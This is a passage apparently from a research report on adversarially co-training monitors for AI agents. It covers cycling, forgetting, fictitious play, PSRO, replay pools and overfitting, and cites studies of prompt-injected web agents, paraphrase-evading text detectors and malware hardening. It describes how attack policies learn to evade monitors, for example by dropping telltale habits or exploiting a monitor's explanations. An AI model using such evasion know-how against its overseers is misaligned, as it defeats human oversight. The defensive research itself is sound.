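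The penalty for drifting from the starting model also helps against one-trick attacks, and in the xy game it damps the spiral. Suppose the attacker starts at x = 1 and incurs a penalty of 0.1(x − 1)². The players then settle at x = 0, but y stays at 0.2 because the monitor has to keep some weight on the feature to stop the attacker from moving back toward x = 1. A monitor trained this way is tuned to a penalized attacker, and a real attacker would face no such penalty. Liu and colleagues used this kind of penalty and Wang and colleagues set theirs to zero, so it isn't essential for a run of AgentSafeEvo's length. Neither team reports a comparison with and without it.

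Self-RedTeam needed other ways to stabilise training because one model plays both attacker and defender. Liu and colleagues found it particularly important to normalise the two roles' rewards separately. If the rewards were pooled while the attacker was winning, nearly everything the defender wrote would score below average, and training would discourage its better answers along with its worse ones. Sharing weights also made the attacker refuse to attack at times, because the defender's caution carried over to it. Liu and colleagues welcome this as a safety feature, but in co-training it would leave the monitor with fewer attacks to train on, which is a reason to keep the attack policy separate.

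A warm start deals with an attacker too weak to learn. AgentSafeEvo's untrained attacker couldn't reliably build valid tasks, so Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 adversarial tasks written by a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and about as many harmless ones. The warm-started attacker succeeded in 55.8% of its attempts against the untrained defender, close to the rate at which almost every group gives a training signal. The drawback is that someone must choose the examples, and the attacker may rarely try attacks outside the six types they covered.

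Kirchner et al. and Deng et al. restarted the monitor from its original weights each round, which removes any damage from the previous round, such as a tendency to give extreme scores. Restarting takes extra computing time, and the new monitor is trained only on attacks the developer has stored. It also can't help an attacker that has fallen behind, as had happened by the end of Kim and Lee's comparison run of the older prover-verifier game.

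### What the two systems' training runs showed

In Self-RedTeam, the defender lost at first, then won increasingly often, while the attacker's success peaked early and declined. Liu and colleagues averaged these curves over eight runs. A defender trained on a fixed set of attacks had smoother curves and soon became almost perfectly harmless on that set. Yet on the adversarial prompts mentioned above, it gave harmful answers 70% of the time, compared with 54% for the defender trained against a learning attacker. On another set of attacks, both defenders gave harmful answers 54% of the time. A smooth curve is therefore a poor sign of robustness, since the easiest way to get one is to train against an opponent that doesn't learn.

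Training only for the game also damaged the model's ordinary answers. Their average length fell from 2,333 to 582, and their win rate in a standard comparison fell from 19.2% to 10.5%. Mixing in supervised training on 30,000 ordinary examples raised the win rate to 16.3%. For a monitor, harmless trajectories from normal work would serve a similar purpose.

AgentSafeEvo's ablations separate the effect of a learning attacker from the effect of the task weights. The first column of results shows the share of attacks that led to unsafe behaviour on the Agent-SafetyBench benchmark, and the second shows the share of simulated household tasks that the defender completed.

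| Version | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.1% | 30.3% |
| Defender trained against a fixed attacker | 31.0% | 30.9% |
| Both trained, no weights | 22.9% | 36.7% |
| Both trained, weights on the attacker only | 14.1% | 29.1% |
| Both trained, weights on the defender only | 15.5% | 34.3% |
| Both trained, weights on both | 17.8% | 43.7% |

The fixed attacker also wrote new tasks throughout the run, so the drop from 31.0% to 22.9% comes from letting the attacker learn. The weights reduced unsafe behaviour further in every combination. Applying them to only one side gave the lowest rates of unsafe behaviour but left the defender less capable than when both sides had them. The household test has only 109 tasks, so the gain from 36.7% to 43.7% is about eight tasks.

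Wang and colleagues also tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against one another, starting from 100 scenarios kept out of training. Both attackers and defenders from later stages did better against every opponent. The final attacker succeeded 92.6% of the time against the untrained defender and 49.8% against the final one. Neither side had collapsed or stopped learning by step 120, but the defender was still far from secure.

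## Cycling and forgetting across rounds

Cycling is when the attacker and the monitor return to strategies they had abandoned. Forgetting is when the monitor can no longer catch attacks it used to catch. Forgetting can cause cycling, but each can occur without the other, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

### Three attack styles

Suppose an attacker has three styles of attack, A, B and C, and the developer can train three monitors, each focused on one style. All three have a false-positive rate of 1%. These are their detection rates:

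| | Style A | Style B | Style C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| Monitor B | 20% | 90% | 20% |
| Monitor C | 20% | 20% | 90% |

The developer starts with monitor A, which catches attack style A, so the attacker learns to use style B. The developer retrains the monitor on the new attacks and gets monitor B. The attacker moves to style C, the developer retrains again, and the attacker goes back to style A, which the monitor now catches only 20% of the time. After each retraining, the monitor catches 90% of attacks in the style it was just trained on, but only 20% of attacks in the style the attacker uses next.

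Forgetting can produce this pattern. Perhaps the network could learn to catch 85% of attacks in all three styles, but it loses its skill at the older ones because the developer trains it only on the latest attacks. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the same risk for a web agent that learns to resist planted instructions. The agent may forget how to resist one kind of attack while learning to resist another, then have to relearn the first when the attacker returns to it.

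Cycling can occur even if the developer has stored every past attack. Suppose each style of attack resembles a different kind of routine work, so that catching 90% of one style uses up the whole allowance of false alarms. The developer then has to choose which style to cover, and the attacker can move to another. Conversely, a monitor can forget style A without any cycling if the attacker never tries A again. This is still a problem because another agent might use A.

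A developer can distinguish the two causes by training a new monitor from the base model on stored attacks of all three styles together. If the new monitor catches them all at the same false-positive rate, the old one had forgotten some of them. If it doesn't, storing more attacks won't help, and the developer needs a larger model, a fuller record of what the agent did or a higher allowed false-positive rate.

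Without any of these, the developer can still catch more than 20% of attacks by keeping all three monitors and choosing one at random for each trajectory. This catches (90 + 20 + 20)/3 ≈ 43% of attacks whatever the attacker does. No other mix guarantees more, because an attacker that picks its style at random limits each monitor to 43%, so the two random choices form an equilibrium. If every attempt does harm, the miss rate is 57%, compared with 80% for any one monitor once the attacker has adapted to it.

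The developer has to choose one of the three monitors at random for each trajectory and keep the choice secret, because an attacker with that information can use a style the monitor misses. Running all three and flagging whatever any of them flags would catch more attacks, but it could triple the false-positive rate.

### Fictitious play

In the basic loop, each side responds to the opponent's latest strategy. In 1951, George Brown proposed fictitious play, in which each side responds to the average of the opponent's past strategies. That same year, Julia Robinson proved that these averages converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, if each side has a finite number of strategies. She did not prove that the latest strategies converge.

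In the three-style game, the attacker would use the style that past monitors covered least, and the developer would then train a monitor for the style that past attackers used most. If play starts with monitor A and ties go to the earlier letter, the developer trains monitor B twice, then C twice, A four times, B three times, C six times and A three times. After these 20 rounds, the developer has 21 monitors: eight for A, five for B and eight for C. Choosing one of them at random for each trajectory would catch about 37% of style B and more of the other two, so the average is approaching the 43% limit.

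The latest monitor catches 90% of style A attacks and 20% of the others, just as the first one did. The developer used the full history of attacks in every round, so forgetting can't explain this result.

A developer who deploys only the latest monitor therefore gets no benefit from Robinson's theorem. To benefit, the developer would have to keep the old monitors in service, set a threshold for each, and choose among them at random. Real co-training also meets the theorem's conditions only roughly, because the two sides' objectives aren't exact opposites and neither side finds its exact best response. According to *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), fictitious play can tolerate approximate responses.

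### Replay pools

The simplest remedy for forgetting is a replay pool, which stores attackers or their outputs from earlier rounds for use in later training. Reusing stored outputs takes little compute because the developer doesn't have to run the old attackers again. If the pool keeps the attackers themselves, the developer can run them on new tasks to give the monitor more varied examples of an old attack style, but each run takes compute.

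The developer must decide how much weight to give each round. In their game on school mathematics, Kim and Lee weighted round i in proportion to 2^i. With rounds 0, 1 and 2 in the pool, the weights are 1, 2 and 4, so the rounds make up 14%, 29% and 57% of the mixture. The newest round makes up just over half the mixture however long the run, and each earlier round has half the share of the one after it.

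If an attacker returns to each style every third round, the style it used least recently still makes up about 14% of the pool. But a style it last used ten rounds ago makes up less than 0.1%, or about one attack in a training set of 1,200. Weighting all rounds equally keeps more old attacks in the pool, but after 20 rounds only 5% of the pool would come from the newest attacker, so the monitor would be slow to learn that attacker's methods.

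Kim and Lee restarted the verifier in every round, so what it could catch depended on the training mixture, not on what it retained from earlier training. Their two published rounds are too few to show whether weighting the mixture this way prevents cycling.

Replay helps only if a single monitor can cover all the styles. Otherwise, the monitor that focuses on the newest style catches 60% of the 57–29–14 pool, while the other two catch 40% and 30%. A developer who picks the best monitor for the pool will pick that one, and the attacker will switch styles as before. Equal weights would turn the developer's side into fictitious play, in which the latest monitor also keeps switching.

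A pool of attacks can also come from a broad search at the start. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes this approach for protecting agents from planted instructions. An attacker first collects successful attacks and earns extra reward for diversity, based on a regularly updated dictionary of attack strategies. The defender then trains on the whole set. A monitor trained this way might see styles A, B and C together in its first round.

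### Double oracle and policy-space response oracles

The double-oracle method calculates the weights on past rounds instead of setting them by a fixed rule. The developer keeps a list of monitors and a list of attackers, tests every pair and works out the equilibrium of the small game they form. Each side then finds its best response to the other side's equilibrium mix and adds that response to its own list. When neither side can find a response that improves its result, the equilibrium of the small game is also an equilibrium of the full game.

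In the three-style game, the lists might start with monitor A and style A. The attacker adds style B, and the developer responds with monitor B. At equilibrium, each side uses its two options equally often, and the monitors catch 55% of attacks. That rate is guaranteed only against styles A and B. The attacker's best response is style C, which each monitor catches only 20% of the time. Once the developer adds monitor C, the equilibrium is the equal mix of all three, which catches 43%, and the method stops.

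Lanctot and colleagues point out that the double-oracle method always reaches an equilibrium in a two-player game but may first have to list every strategy, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. The three-style game has the same structure. Three styles are easy to list, but an agent that can vary its actions over hundreds of steps may have far more styles than a developer could list.

Lanctot and colleagues adapted the method to neural networks as policy-space response oracles (PSRO). PSRO uses reinforcement learning to train an approximate best response to a mix of saved opponents, and fills in the table of results by simulating games. The developer can choose any rule for setting the mix. Putting all the weight on the latest opponent gives the basic co-training loop, spreading it equally over earlier opponents gives fictitious play, and using the equilibrium weights gives the double-oracle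 method. Lanctot and colleagues gave every saved opponent at least a small weight, because a policy trained only against the equilibrium mix may do badly in situations that the mix never produces.

In a small poker game, PSRO and a faster parallel version of it approached equilibrium more quickly at first than a neural version of fictitious play, but they then levelled off and fictitious play ended up closer. A laser-tag game gave some evidence about deploying only the last policy. Lanctot and colleagues measured how much reward two players lost when they came from different training runs instead of the same one. With the parallel version, the mix of saved policies lost less than the last policy alone on two maps (5.5% versus 14.7%, and 8.2% versus 27%) and slightly more on a third (15.0% versus 11.8%).

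PSRO takes a lot of compute because each new policy may have to relearn basic skills, and the table grows with the square of the number of rounds. But filling the table takes less compute for monitors than for most games. If a monitor reads only finished trajectories, a saved attacker behaves the same way whichever monitor will read its output, so the developer can collect each attacker's trajectories once and show them to every monitor. With 20 attackers, 20 monitors and 500 attempts by each attacker, this takes 10,000 agent runs and 200,000 monitor readings, instead of 200,000 of each. This doesn't work if the monitor can block actions partway through a run, because the agent will then react to the monitor.

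More rounds also bring diminishing returns. On the third laser-tag map, increasing the levels of responses from three to five cut the loss from 24.6% to 15.6%, but increasing them to ten cut it only to 15.0%.

### Populations of attackers

A developer can also train against a population of attackers in every round. ARLAS, a web-agent system built by Wang and colleagues at Google, uses saved versions of its attacker as this population. The attacker plants instructions in web pages to make the agent reveal private data, and the agent tries to finish its task without revealing any. In each training episode, the latest agent faces an attacker drawn with equal probability from all the saved versions. The attacker trains only against the latest agent, so it isn't rewarded for exploits that work only on older ones. The agent's training therefore resembles fictitious play, while the attacker's training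 is the same as in the basic loop.

Wang and colleagues compared this with training only against the latest attacker, using Gemma 3 12B. They tested each finished agent against four attackers, one untrained and three from different training methods. On average, attacks succeeded 12% of the time against the agent trained with the population, 15% against the agent trained without it, and 19% against the untrained agent. Most of the difference between the two trained agents came from the strongest attacker, which succeeded 34% of the time against the population-trained agent and 41% against the other. But the population-trained agent had trained against earlier versions of that attacker, which may have given it an advantage. The reason for keeping old attackers also applies to training monitors, but these success rates don't, because ARLAS has no separate monitor.

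Equal sampling has the same drawback as an equally weighted replay pool. After 15 rounds, the newest attacker appears in only about 7% of the agent's training episodes. The same network must also learn to handle every member of the population.

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, instead trained many opponents at once, identical except for their random seeds. They then measured how many steps a new adversary had to train before it could beat the finished policy. In laser tag, this took almost twice as many steps for a policy trained against 80 opponents as for one trained by playing against itself. But training the policy and its 80 opponents took 81 times as many steps as training the policy alone. In a simpler pushing game, two opponents worked about as well as 16. Czempin and Gleave think the number needed may depend mostly on how many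 distinct high-level strategies a game allows. If so, the size of a population is a poor measure of its value for training a monitor, since a monitor trained against 80 attackers that all use style A would not learn to catch style B.

### Testing every monitor against every attacker

A developer who compares each monitor only with the attackers just before and after it can easily overlook cycling. A better test is to save the monitor and the attacker from every round and test every monitor against every attacker. All the saved monitors should run at the same false-positive rate. Four rounds of the three-style game, starting with an attacker that uses style A, give these detection rates:

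| | Attacker 1 (A) | Attacker 2 (B) | Attacker 3 (C) | Attacker 4 (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor 1 | 90% | 20% | 20% | 90% |
| Monitor 2 | 20% | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| Monitor 3 | 20% | 20% | 90% | 20% |
| Monitor 4 | 90% | 20% | 20% | 90% |

The diagonal shows that each monitor scores 90% against the attacker it has just trained on. The cells below the diagonal test monitors against older attackers. A drop there, such as monitor 2's 20% against attacker 1, shows that the monitor lost an old skill in retraining. The first and fourth rows are identical, as are the first and fourth columns, so both sides have returned to where they started. If the monitors were improving steadily, the scores in every column would rise from top to bottom.

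Wang and colleagues published a table of this kind for ARLAS. It gives the attacker's success rate against Gemma 3 12B, so lower numbers are better for the agent. The attacker and the agent first learned to imitate successful examples from larger models, then trained against each other for 15 iterations.

| | Untrained agent | Agent after imitation | Agent after 5 iterations | Agent after 10 | Agent after 15 |
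|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 2% | 6% | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| Attacker after imitation | 16% | 22% | 16% | 13% | 11% |
| Attacker after 5 iterations | 29% | 30% | 24% | 19% | 19% |
| Attacker after 10 | 44% | 45% | 41% | 31% | 25% |
| Attacker after 15 | 55% | 53% | 45% | 42% | 37% |

From the imitation stage onwards, the attacker's success never rises against later versions of the agent, so the agent kept its resistance to old attackers as it learned to resist new ones. But the attacker improved faster than the agent, and its success against the agent from the same stage rose from 22% after imitation to 37% at the end. AgentSafeEvo's test across training stages showed no sign of cycling either.

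The results for a second model, Qwen3 14B, are less clear. The final attacker succeeded 10% of the time against the agent from iteration 10 and 17% of the time against the final agent. The higher rate against the final agent could be a sign of forgetting, but the attacker had trained against the latest agents and may have learned to exploit their particular weaknesses. Wang and colleagues attribute the uneven results to Qwen's low success rates at the start, which left little room for improvement.

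A table can also miss a cycle if it leaves out too many rounds. A developer who saved only every third round of the three-style game would have only style-A attackers and monitors, and every cell would read 90%. The ARLAS tables include only every fifth training iteration, and they average three training runs, which could blur cycles whose lengths differed between runs.

### Retraining in a simulated robotics game

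In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries and defences in succession in a game between two simulated humanoids, where a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The normal blocker beat the original runner 48% of the time. An adversarial blocker, trained against that runner while the runner's weights stayed fixed, won 87% of the time without ever touching it.

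When Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against the adversary, the adversary's win rate fell to about 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against the normal blocker. Training on a random mix of the adversary and the normal blocker, which amounts to a very small replay pool, reduced the forgetting, but the normal blocker still won 57% of the time, up from 48% before the retraining.

Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against both retrained runners. The new adversaries used a different tactic and won at least as often as the first adversary had. They also beat the original runner, so the sequence had not simply returned to an earlier strategy.

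In another test, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner to the blocker by fixing the part of its input that gave the blocker's position. The blind runner beat the adversary 99% of the time but lost to the normal blocker 78% of the time. The adversary beats the normal runner, the normal runner is about even with the normal blocker, the normal blocker beats the blind runner, and the blind runner beats the adversary. These players therefore can't be ranked from strongest to weakest, so a loop that always trains against the latest opponent could cycle.

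A later, informal project in the same game alternated training for longer and did find loops of blockers and runners that beat one another, although the lowest win rate in a loop was only about 54%. When the runner trained against a single adversary, whichever side was training generally gained the advantage. Adding the normal blocker made the results more stable. However, against five adversaries and the normal blocker, the runner ended up losing, possibly because its network was no larger than each opponent's but had to handle all six. These networks had only two layers of 64 units. A monitor built on a language model has far more capacity, so the limit on false alarms is more likely than capacity to restrict how many attack styles it can cover.

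## Overfitting to the attacker used in training

A co-training run can stay stable, avoid cycling and still produce a monitor that catches little beyond the attacks in its training data. Such a monitor has overfitted to the training attacker. A developer can measure this as the difference between two miss rates at the same false-positive rate:

overfitting gap = (miss rate against other attackers) − (miss rate against the training attacker)

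The comparison is fair only if the attackers are about equally strong. They should start from models of about the same ability, train against the monitor for about as long, and complete their harmful tasks about as often. If a monitor misses 5% of a weak attacker's attempts and 40% of a much stronger one's, the gap may be due entirely to the difference in strength rather than to which attacker supplied the monitor's training data.

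### Causes of the gap

The simplest cause is that the training data contains too few kinds of attack. If every training task lets the attacker steal data but none lets it sabotage code, the monitor gets no examples of sabotage, and adding more examples of theft won't fix that.

The monitor may also learn to recognise the attacker's style instead of the harm. Often one model writes all the harmful trajectories and a different model writes the harmless ones. Any habit that distinguishes the two models then predicts the label as well as the harm does, and may be easier to learn. A developer can check for this by giving the attack policy honest tasks. If a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary work flags 30% of the attack policy's honest work, it is partly recognising the author. Adding that honest work to the training data, labelled harmless, makes authorship less predictive of the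 label.

Sometimes the tasks allow many kinds of attack but the attacker stops exploring, as Liu and colleagues' attacker did when it trained against a fixed defender. The resulting data looks like data from too narrow a set of tasks, but new tasks won't help much if the attacker uses the same few methods on them. Rewarding variety or restarting the attacker from other random seeds might help. A developer can tell the two problems apart by training a second attacker on the same tasks. If it finds methods that the first attacker never used, the tasks weren't what limited the first attacker.

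### Tests, from weak to strong

A developer can look for the gap with four tests, listed here from the weakest to the strongest.

1. New attempts by the training attacker. These show whether the monitor has memorised particular trajectories, but they have the same style and use the same kinds of attack as the training data.
2. A held-out attack family, meaning a kind of attack that the developer kept out of training. This can reveal that the training data was too narrow. It covers only families that somebody thought of, though, and if the same model writes the attacks, its style may still give them away.
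3. A held-out task domain, such as office work for a monitor trained on coding. Harmless work looks different there too, so the developer has to measure the false-positive rate again. Beigi and colleagues' Auditor was close to guessing when it moved to or from programming.
4. A fresh attacker, which trains from scratch against the finished monitor. Only this test searches for the weaknesses that the monitor has now.

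Testing against a fresh attacker can still make the monitor look more robust than it is if that attacker trains only briefly or starts from the same base model as the training attacker. The result would be more trustworthy if the test used several seeds and a second base model, and gave each fresh attacker at least as much training as an attacker gets in one co-training round.

In a hypothetical example, a developer co-trains a monitor on coding tasks against an attacker that usually writes long comments in its code. At a 1% false-positive rate, the monitor then catches 95% of 600 harmful trajectories that contain long comments, but only 35% of 600 harmful trajectories that don't.

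| Test | Harmful attempts with long comments | Harmful attempts not flagged | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New attempts by the training attacker | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| Held-out attack family | 450 | 120 | 20% |
| Held-out task domain | 300 | 210 | 35% |
| Fresh attacker | 0 | 390 | 65% |

The monitor appears excellent when tested on new attempts by the training attacker. But the fresh attacker earns more reward without the comments, so it drops them and evades the monitor 13 times as often as the training attacker does.

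The difference of 60 points between those two tests overstates the overfitting, because the fresh attacker trained against the finished monitor and the training attacker did not. For a fair comparison, the developer also trains the training attacker against the finished monitor, in a phase of the same length. Suppose it still writes long comments in 80% of its harmful attempts, because it rarely tries working without them. The monitor's miss rate against it then rises to 17%. Overfitting therefore accounts for 48 of the 60 points, and the other 12 come from letting the attacker adapt to the finished monitor.

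### A text detector trained against a paraphraser

An early version of this kind of training was used to detect machine-written text. *RADAR* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2023) trained a detector together with a paraphraser that rewrote machine-written passages. The paraphraser earned more reward when the detector rated its rewrites as more likely to be human-written, plus a small bonus for unpredictable output so that it kept exploring. The detector learned from human text, the original machine text and the rewrites. Hu and colleagues then tested the detector on text from eight language models in four collections.

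RADAR's detector had an average AUC of 0.922 against the paraphraser it was trained with and 0.857 against one built on GPT-3.5-Turbo, which played no part in training. An OpenAI detector without this training scored 0.627 against the GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphraser. RADAR's drop was modest on average but varied a lot by type of text. On news articles, the new paraphraser was slightly easier to catch than the old one, while on essays by non-native English speakers the AUC fell from 0.932 to 0.763.

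A less obvious sign of overfitting is that the detector's AUC was only 0.856 on unparaphrased machine text. The training paraphraser's rewrites were easier to detect than the originals, even though it was meant to make text harder to detect. The detector had probably learned some of that paraphraser's patterns. GPT-3.5-Turbo followed a fixed prompt and never learned from the detector's outputs, so testing with it is much weaker than testing with a new attacker that does.

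*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested twelve detectors on text from 11 language models in eight domains, with each detector's threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate. RADAR caught 70.9% of unaltered machine text and 67.3% after paraphrasing by another model. Of the six kinds of alteration the paper compared in detail, the most damaging to RADAR lowered its detection rate to 59.3%. The same alteration lowered the rate of Binoculars, a strong detector that doesn't use adversarial training, from 79.6% to 37.7%. Training against one paraphraser had therefore given RADAR some protection against other kinds of change.

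Changing the subject matter reduced RADAR's detection rate far more. RADAR caught 99.9% of news articles written by ChatGPT and by GPT-4, but only 0.4% and 0.7% of their film reviews. Both rates are below its overall false positive rate of 5% on human writing. Dugan and colleagues attribute failures like this to the training data, since detectors do better on the domains and language models they were trained on. The paraphraser could not have exposed this weakness because it only rewrote passages from the training collection.

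In *Fight Poison with Poison*, Duan, Zhou and Li (2026) retrained RADAR's design with a smaller network and much less data than the original, using between 32 and 256 labelled examples. The results depended heavily on the random seed. With 256 examples from the RAID collection, accuracy averaged 77% over three seeds with a standard deviation of 24 points, where guessing would give 50%. Under a strong rewriting attack, the accuracy of the retrained RADAR and the other earlier detectors in the comparison fell close to chance.

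Duan and colleagues trained their detector against an attacker that draws on a growing pool of earlier texts, and used a second training objective to keep learning steady when examples are few. The detector's average accuracy was 93.6%, compared with 85.4% for RADAR's design, and it varied much less between seeds. Four attacks had an average success rate of 10.0% against it. Because the training objective changed along with the attacker, the improvement can't be attributed to more varied attacks alone. The four attacks were also existing methods, and none was trained against the finished detector.

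### When robustness to one attack carries over to another

RADAR's later tests varied only the attack, not what the detector had trained on. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) varied both in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They studied three kinds of model that, like a monitor, score text: retrievers, which find passages relevant to a search; rerankers, which sort those passages; and reward models, which rate a chat model's answers. During training they altered texts and penalised the model whenever an alteration raised the score. This method is simpler than co-training because no attacker learned from round to round, but it shows clearly what carries over from one attack family to another.

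The attacks either edit the words of a text or insert new text into it. An edit succeeds if it makes an irrelevant passage rank first or a bad answer outscore a good one. An inserted sentence succeeds if it raises the score at all. The table gives success rates against the reranker, which has 0.6 billion parameters.

| Alterations used in training | Crude edits | Guided word swaps | Natural-looking word swaps | Inserted sentences |
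|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 97.9% | 93.8% | 21.1% |
| Crude edits | 75.6% | 95.2% | 90.7% | 23.0% |
| Guided word swaps | 85.2% | 88.3% | 91.4% | 21.8% |
| Inserted text | 96.2% | 100% | 95.9% | 0.2% |
| Combination | 80.8% | 94.5% | 92.4% | 0.3% |

Training the reranker on crude edits gave some protection against guided swaps, and vice versa, but neither helped against inserted sentences. Training on inserted text almost removed that weakness but made the reranker slightly easier to fool with edits. Combining these methods, along with small disturbances to the numbers that represent each word, protected well against insertions but less well against edits than specialised training did.

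For the reward model, by contrast, training only on inserted text also reduced the success rate of crude edits, from 93.3% to 85.0%. A developer therefore can't assume that transfer between two attack families will be the same for every model. Training on paraphrases, which change the wording of a text but not its quality, helped very little with any of the three.

None of the training used natural-looking word swaps, so that column tests the models on a held-out family of attacks. Combined training barely lowered the attack success rate, from 93.8% to 92.4% for the reranker and from 99.3% to 97.0% for the reward model. It did make the attacks slower, raising the average number of edits needed against the reward model from 49 to 83. Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 steps of editing and found that a smaller limit made a hardened model look much safer than it was. A developer who stopped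 training a fresh attacker too early would overestimate a monitor's safety in the same way.

Tamber and colleagues also used the hardened reward models for their intended purpose, training a chat model by reinforcement learning. The chat model is a new kind of attacker, because it can learn to exploit the reward model's flaws. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an ordinary reward model and with a hardened one, and had a language model compare the results. With a weak penalty for drifting from the original model, the judge preferred the chat model trained with the hardened reward model in 46.3% of comparisons and the other in 42.6%. With a stronger penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. The chat models trained with hardened reward models also drifted less.

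These differences are small, and preference and drift are only indirect evidence of less cheating. However, a reward model with heavier adversarial training had a worse loss than the ordinary one when predicting held-out human preferences, yet the chat model trained with it still won. Better general accuracy can't explain that result, so the robustness itself probably helped against a learner that the adversarial training had not included.

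### Two ways of hardening malware detectors

*REPLICANT* trains the same seven Android malware detectors against different attackers, which comes closer to isolating the attacker's effect. Over 15 rounds, the researchers hardened each detector against either a reinforcement-learning policy or attacks optimised separately for each sample. Both kinds of attacker then tried to get malware past the finished detectors, with full access to their scores. The test samples dated from the two years after the training data and included only malware that every detector recognised in its original form. The attackers' success rates are therefore the detectors' miss rates, averaged here over the seven detectors.

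| Detectors hardened against | Success of the learned policy | Success of per-sample attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The learned policy | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Per-sample attacks | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Detectors hardened against the learned policy had a gap of about 6 points between the attacker used in training and the other attacker, compared with about 27 points for detectors hardened against per-sample attacks. The detectors hardened against the learned policy even resisted per-sample attacks better than the detectors trained on those attacks.

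The researchers attribute this to how varied the attacks are. The per-sample method is greedy and deterministic, so it makes the same few changes in every round, and the detector learns to recognise them. The learned policy supplies far more variety because the pipeline keeps successful attacks from throughout the policy's training.

That explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of varied attacks from that of a stronger attacker. In the study's tests on unhardened detectors, where the attacker had less access, the learned policy succeeded 78.8% of the time and the per-sample method 65.2%. Part of the difference between the two gaps may arise because training against a stronger attacker helps against a weaker one, but not the reverse. A cleaner comparison would train detectors on equal numbers of successful attacks from the same policy, varied in one case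 and repetitive in the other.

The detectors also differed widely, which the averages don't show. After 15 rounds of training against per-sample attacks, the simplest detector, a linear one, still missed 100% of them, and a sturdier linear design missed 49.3%. Against the other five detectors, per-sample attacks succeeded on average about 19% of the time after hardening with the learned policy and 20% after hardening with the per-sample attacks themselves. Training against the policy therefore protected these five from an unfamiliar attacker about as well as direct training did. The learned policy succeeded against the same five on average about 10% of the time after hardening with the policy and 58% after hardening with per-sample attacks.

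The hardened detectors initially did worse on ordinary samples. In the first month of testing, the average F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 80.4 for the original detectors, 74.8 for those trained against the policy, and 77.3 for those trained against per-sample attacks. Over three years, as malware changed and all the detectors became outdated, the hardened ones did slightly better than the originals.

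Hardening protected detectors much less once attackers could use modifications that were missing from training. In a further experiment, the researchers repeated the hardening with only half of the modifications normally open to the attackers, then restored the rest in steps. The learned policy succeeded against detectors hardened with it 8.7% of the time when limited to the half used in training, and 91.3% of the time with the full set. Against detectors hardened with per-sample attacks, its success rate rose from 49.5% to 96.1%. Diversity helped at every step, but with the full set it lowered the success rate by only about five points.

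The hardened detectors looked much more robust against old attackers than against new ones. Learned policies that the researchers had trained earlier and then left unchanged evaded them only about 0.1% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the new attackers in the table. The two tests cover different periods and average their results differently, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Updating the hardened detectors each month with ordinary new samples also weakened them, raising the unchanged policies' success rate to 19.4%. Adding a round of adversarial training to each update kept the rate at 0.6%, with almost no loss in ordinary performance. An agent monitor that a developer regularly updates on new harmless work might also need adversarial training with each update.

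### What diversity can and can't supply

In these studies, diverse training attacks protected against new arrangements of familiar attacks much more reliably than against unfamiliar ones. The malware policy explored widely within its set of modifications, and the detectors held up until that set grew. Combined training protected against the attack families it included but hardly lowered the success rate of natural-looking word swaps. RADAR's paraphraser earned a bonus for varied output but still left film reviews almost entirely uncovered. The number of training attacks is therefore a poor guide to how well they prepare a monitor. A thousand attempts that differ in the harm they do, the tools they use and the kind of work they hide in would probably prepare an agent monitor better than a million rewordings of one theft.

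That kind of diversity is harder to supply when the attacker is an agent. The malware attackers chose from a few thousand known modifications that left the harmful function intact, and the text detectors judged one passage at a time. An agent can change its goal as well as its method, and can spread an attack over hundreds of steps. Labeling also took almost no work in these studies, because modified malware is still malware and paraphrased machine text still counts as machine-written. When an attack policy tries something new on an agent task, someone has to determine whether it did harm, and the most unusual attempts are likely to be the hardest to label.

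Monitors built on large language models have an advantage over these detectors because they have already learned a good deal about harm before they are trained as monitors. Training Martin and Roger's monitor only on conversations about cyberattacks gave most of the benefit of training it on dangerous agent actions, even though those two kinds of data differ much more than news articles and film reviews do. But their test data came from agents that had not learned to evade the monitor. Results from malware detectors and small text classifiers can't show whether that prior knowledge still helps once an attacker has trained against the monitor.

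## Attackers stronger than those used in training

A fair test of overfitting uses attackers about as strong as those in training, but a deployed monitor may face stronger ones. These attackers may use a more capable model, search for longer, have more information about the monitor, or have a wider range of actions. Extra rounds of co-training help much more against some of these advantages than against others.

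### Four ways to be stronger

A more capable model can plan a longer deception and better understand the system it is sabotaging. More rounds with the old attacker are unlikely to prepare the monitor for this, because that attacker stays fairly close to its starting model. The developer has to replace it with a better model. A natural choice is a copy of the agent the monitor will watch, which is available as soon as the agent is. The developer would then have to repeat the co-training for each new agent before deploying it.

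An attacker can also search for longer, either by training for more steps or by making more attempts at the same task. In deployment, the first flag may end the search, so a long search is most dangerous when the attacker can practise on a copy of the monitor. More co-training helps, but the developer has to divide the compute between rounds. If 10,000 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day) are split evenly among ten attackers, each trained from scratch, each attacker gets at most 1,000. An attacker that uses 2,000 GPU-days against the finished monitor then searches at least twice as long as any attacker the monitor was trained against.

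Training can more easily cover attackers who know a lot about the monitor, because the developer decides what the training attacker sees. The developer can give it the monitor's flags, scores, written explanations or even weights, which is more than most real attackers would get. In Man and colleagues' experiment, hiding the guardrail's explanations from the training attacker removed the benefit of co-training. But each training attacker learns about the monitor as it is in that round, and retraining then changes the monitor.

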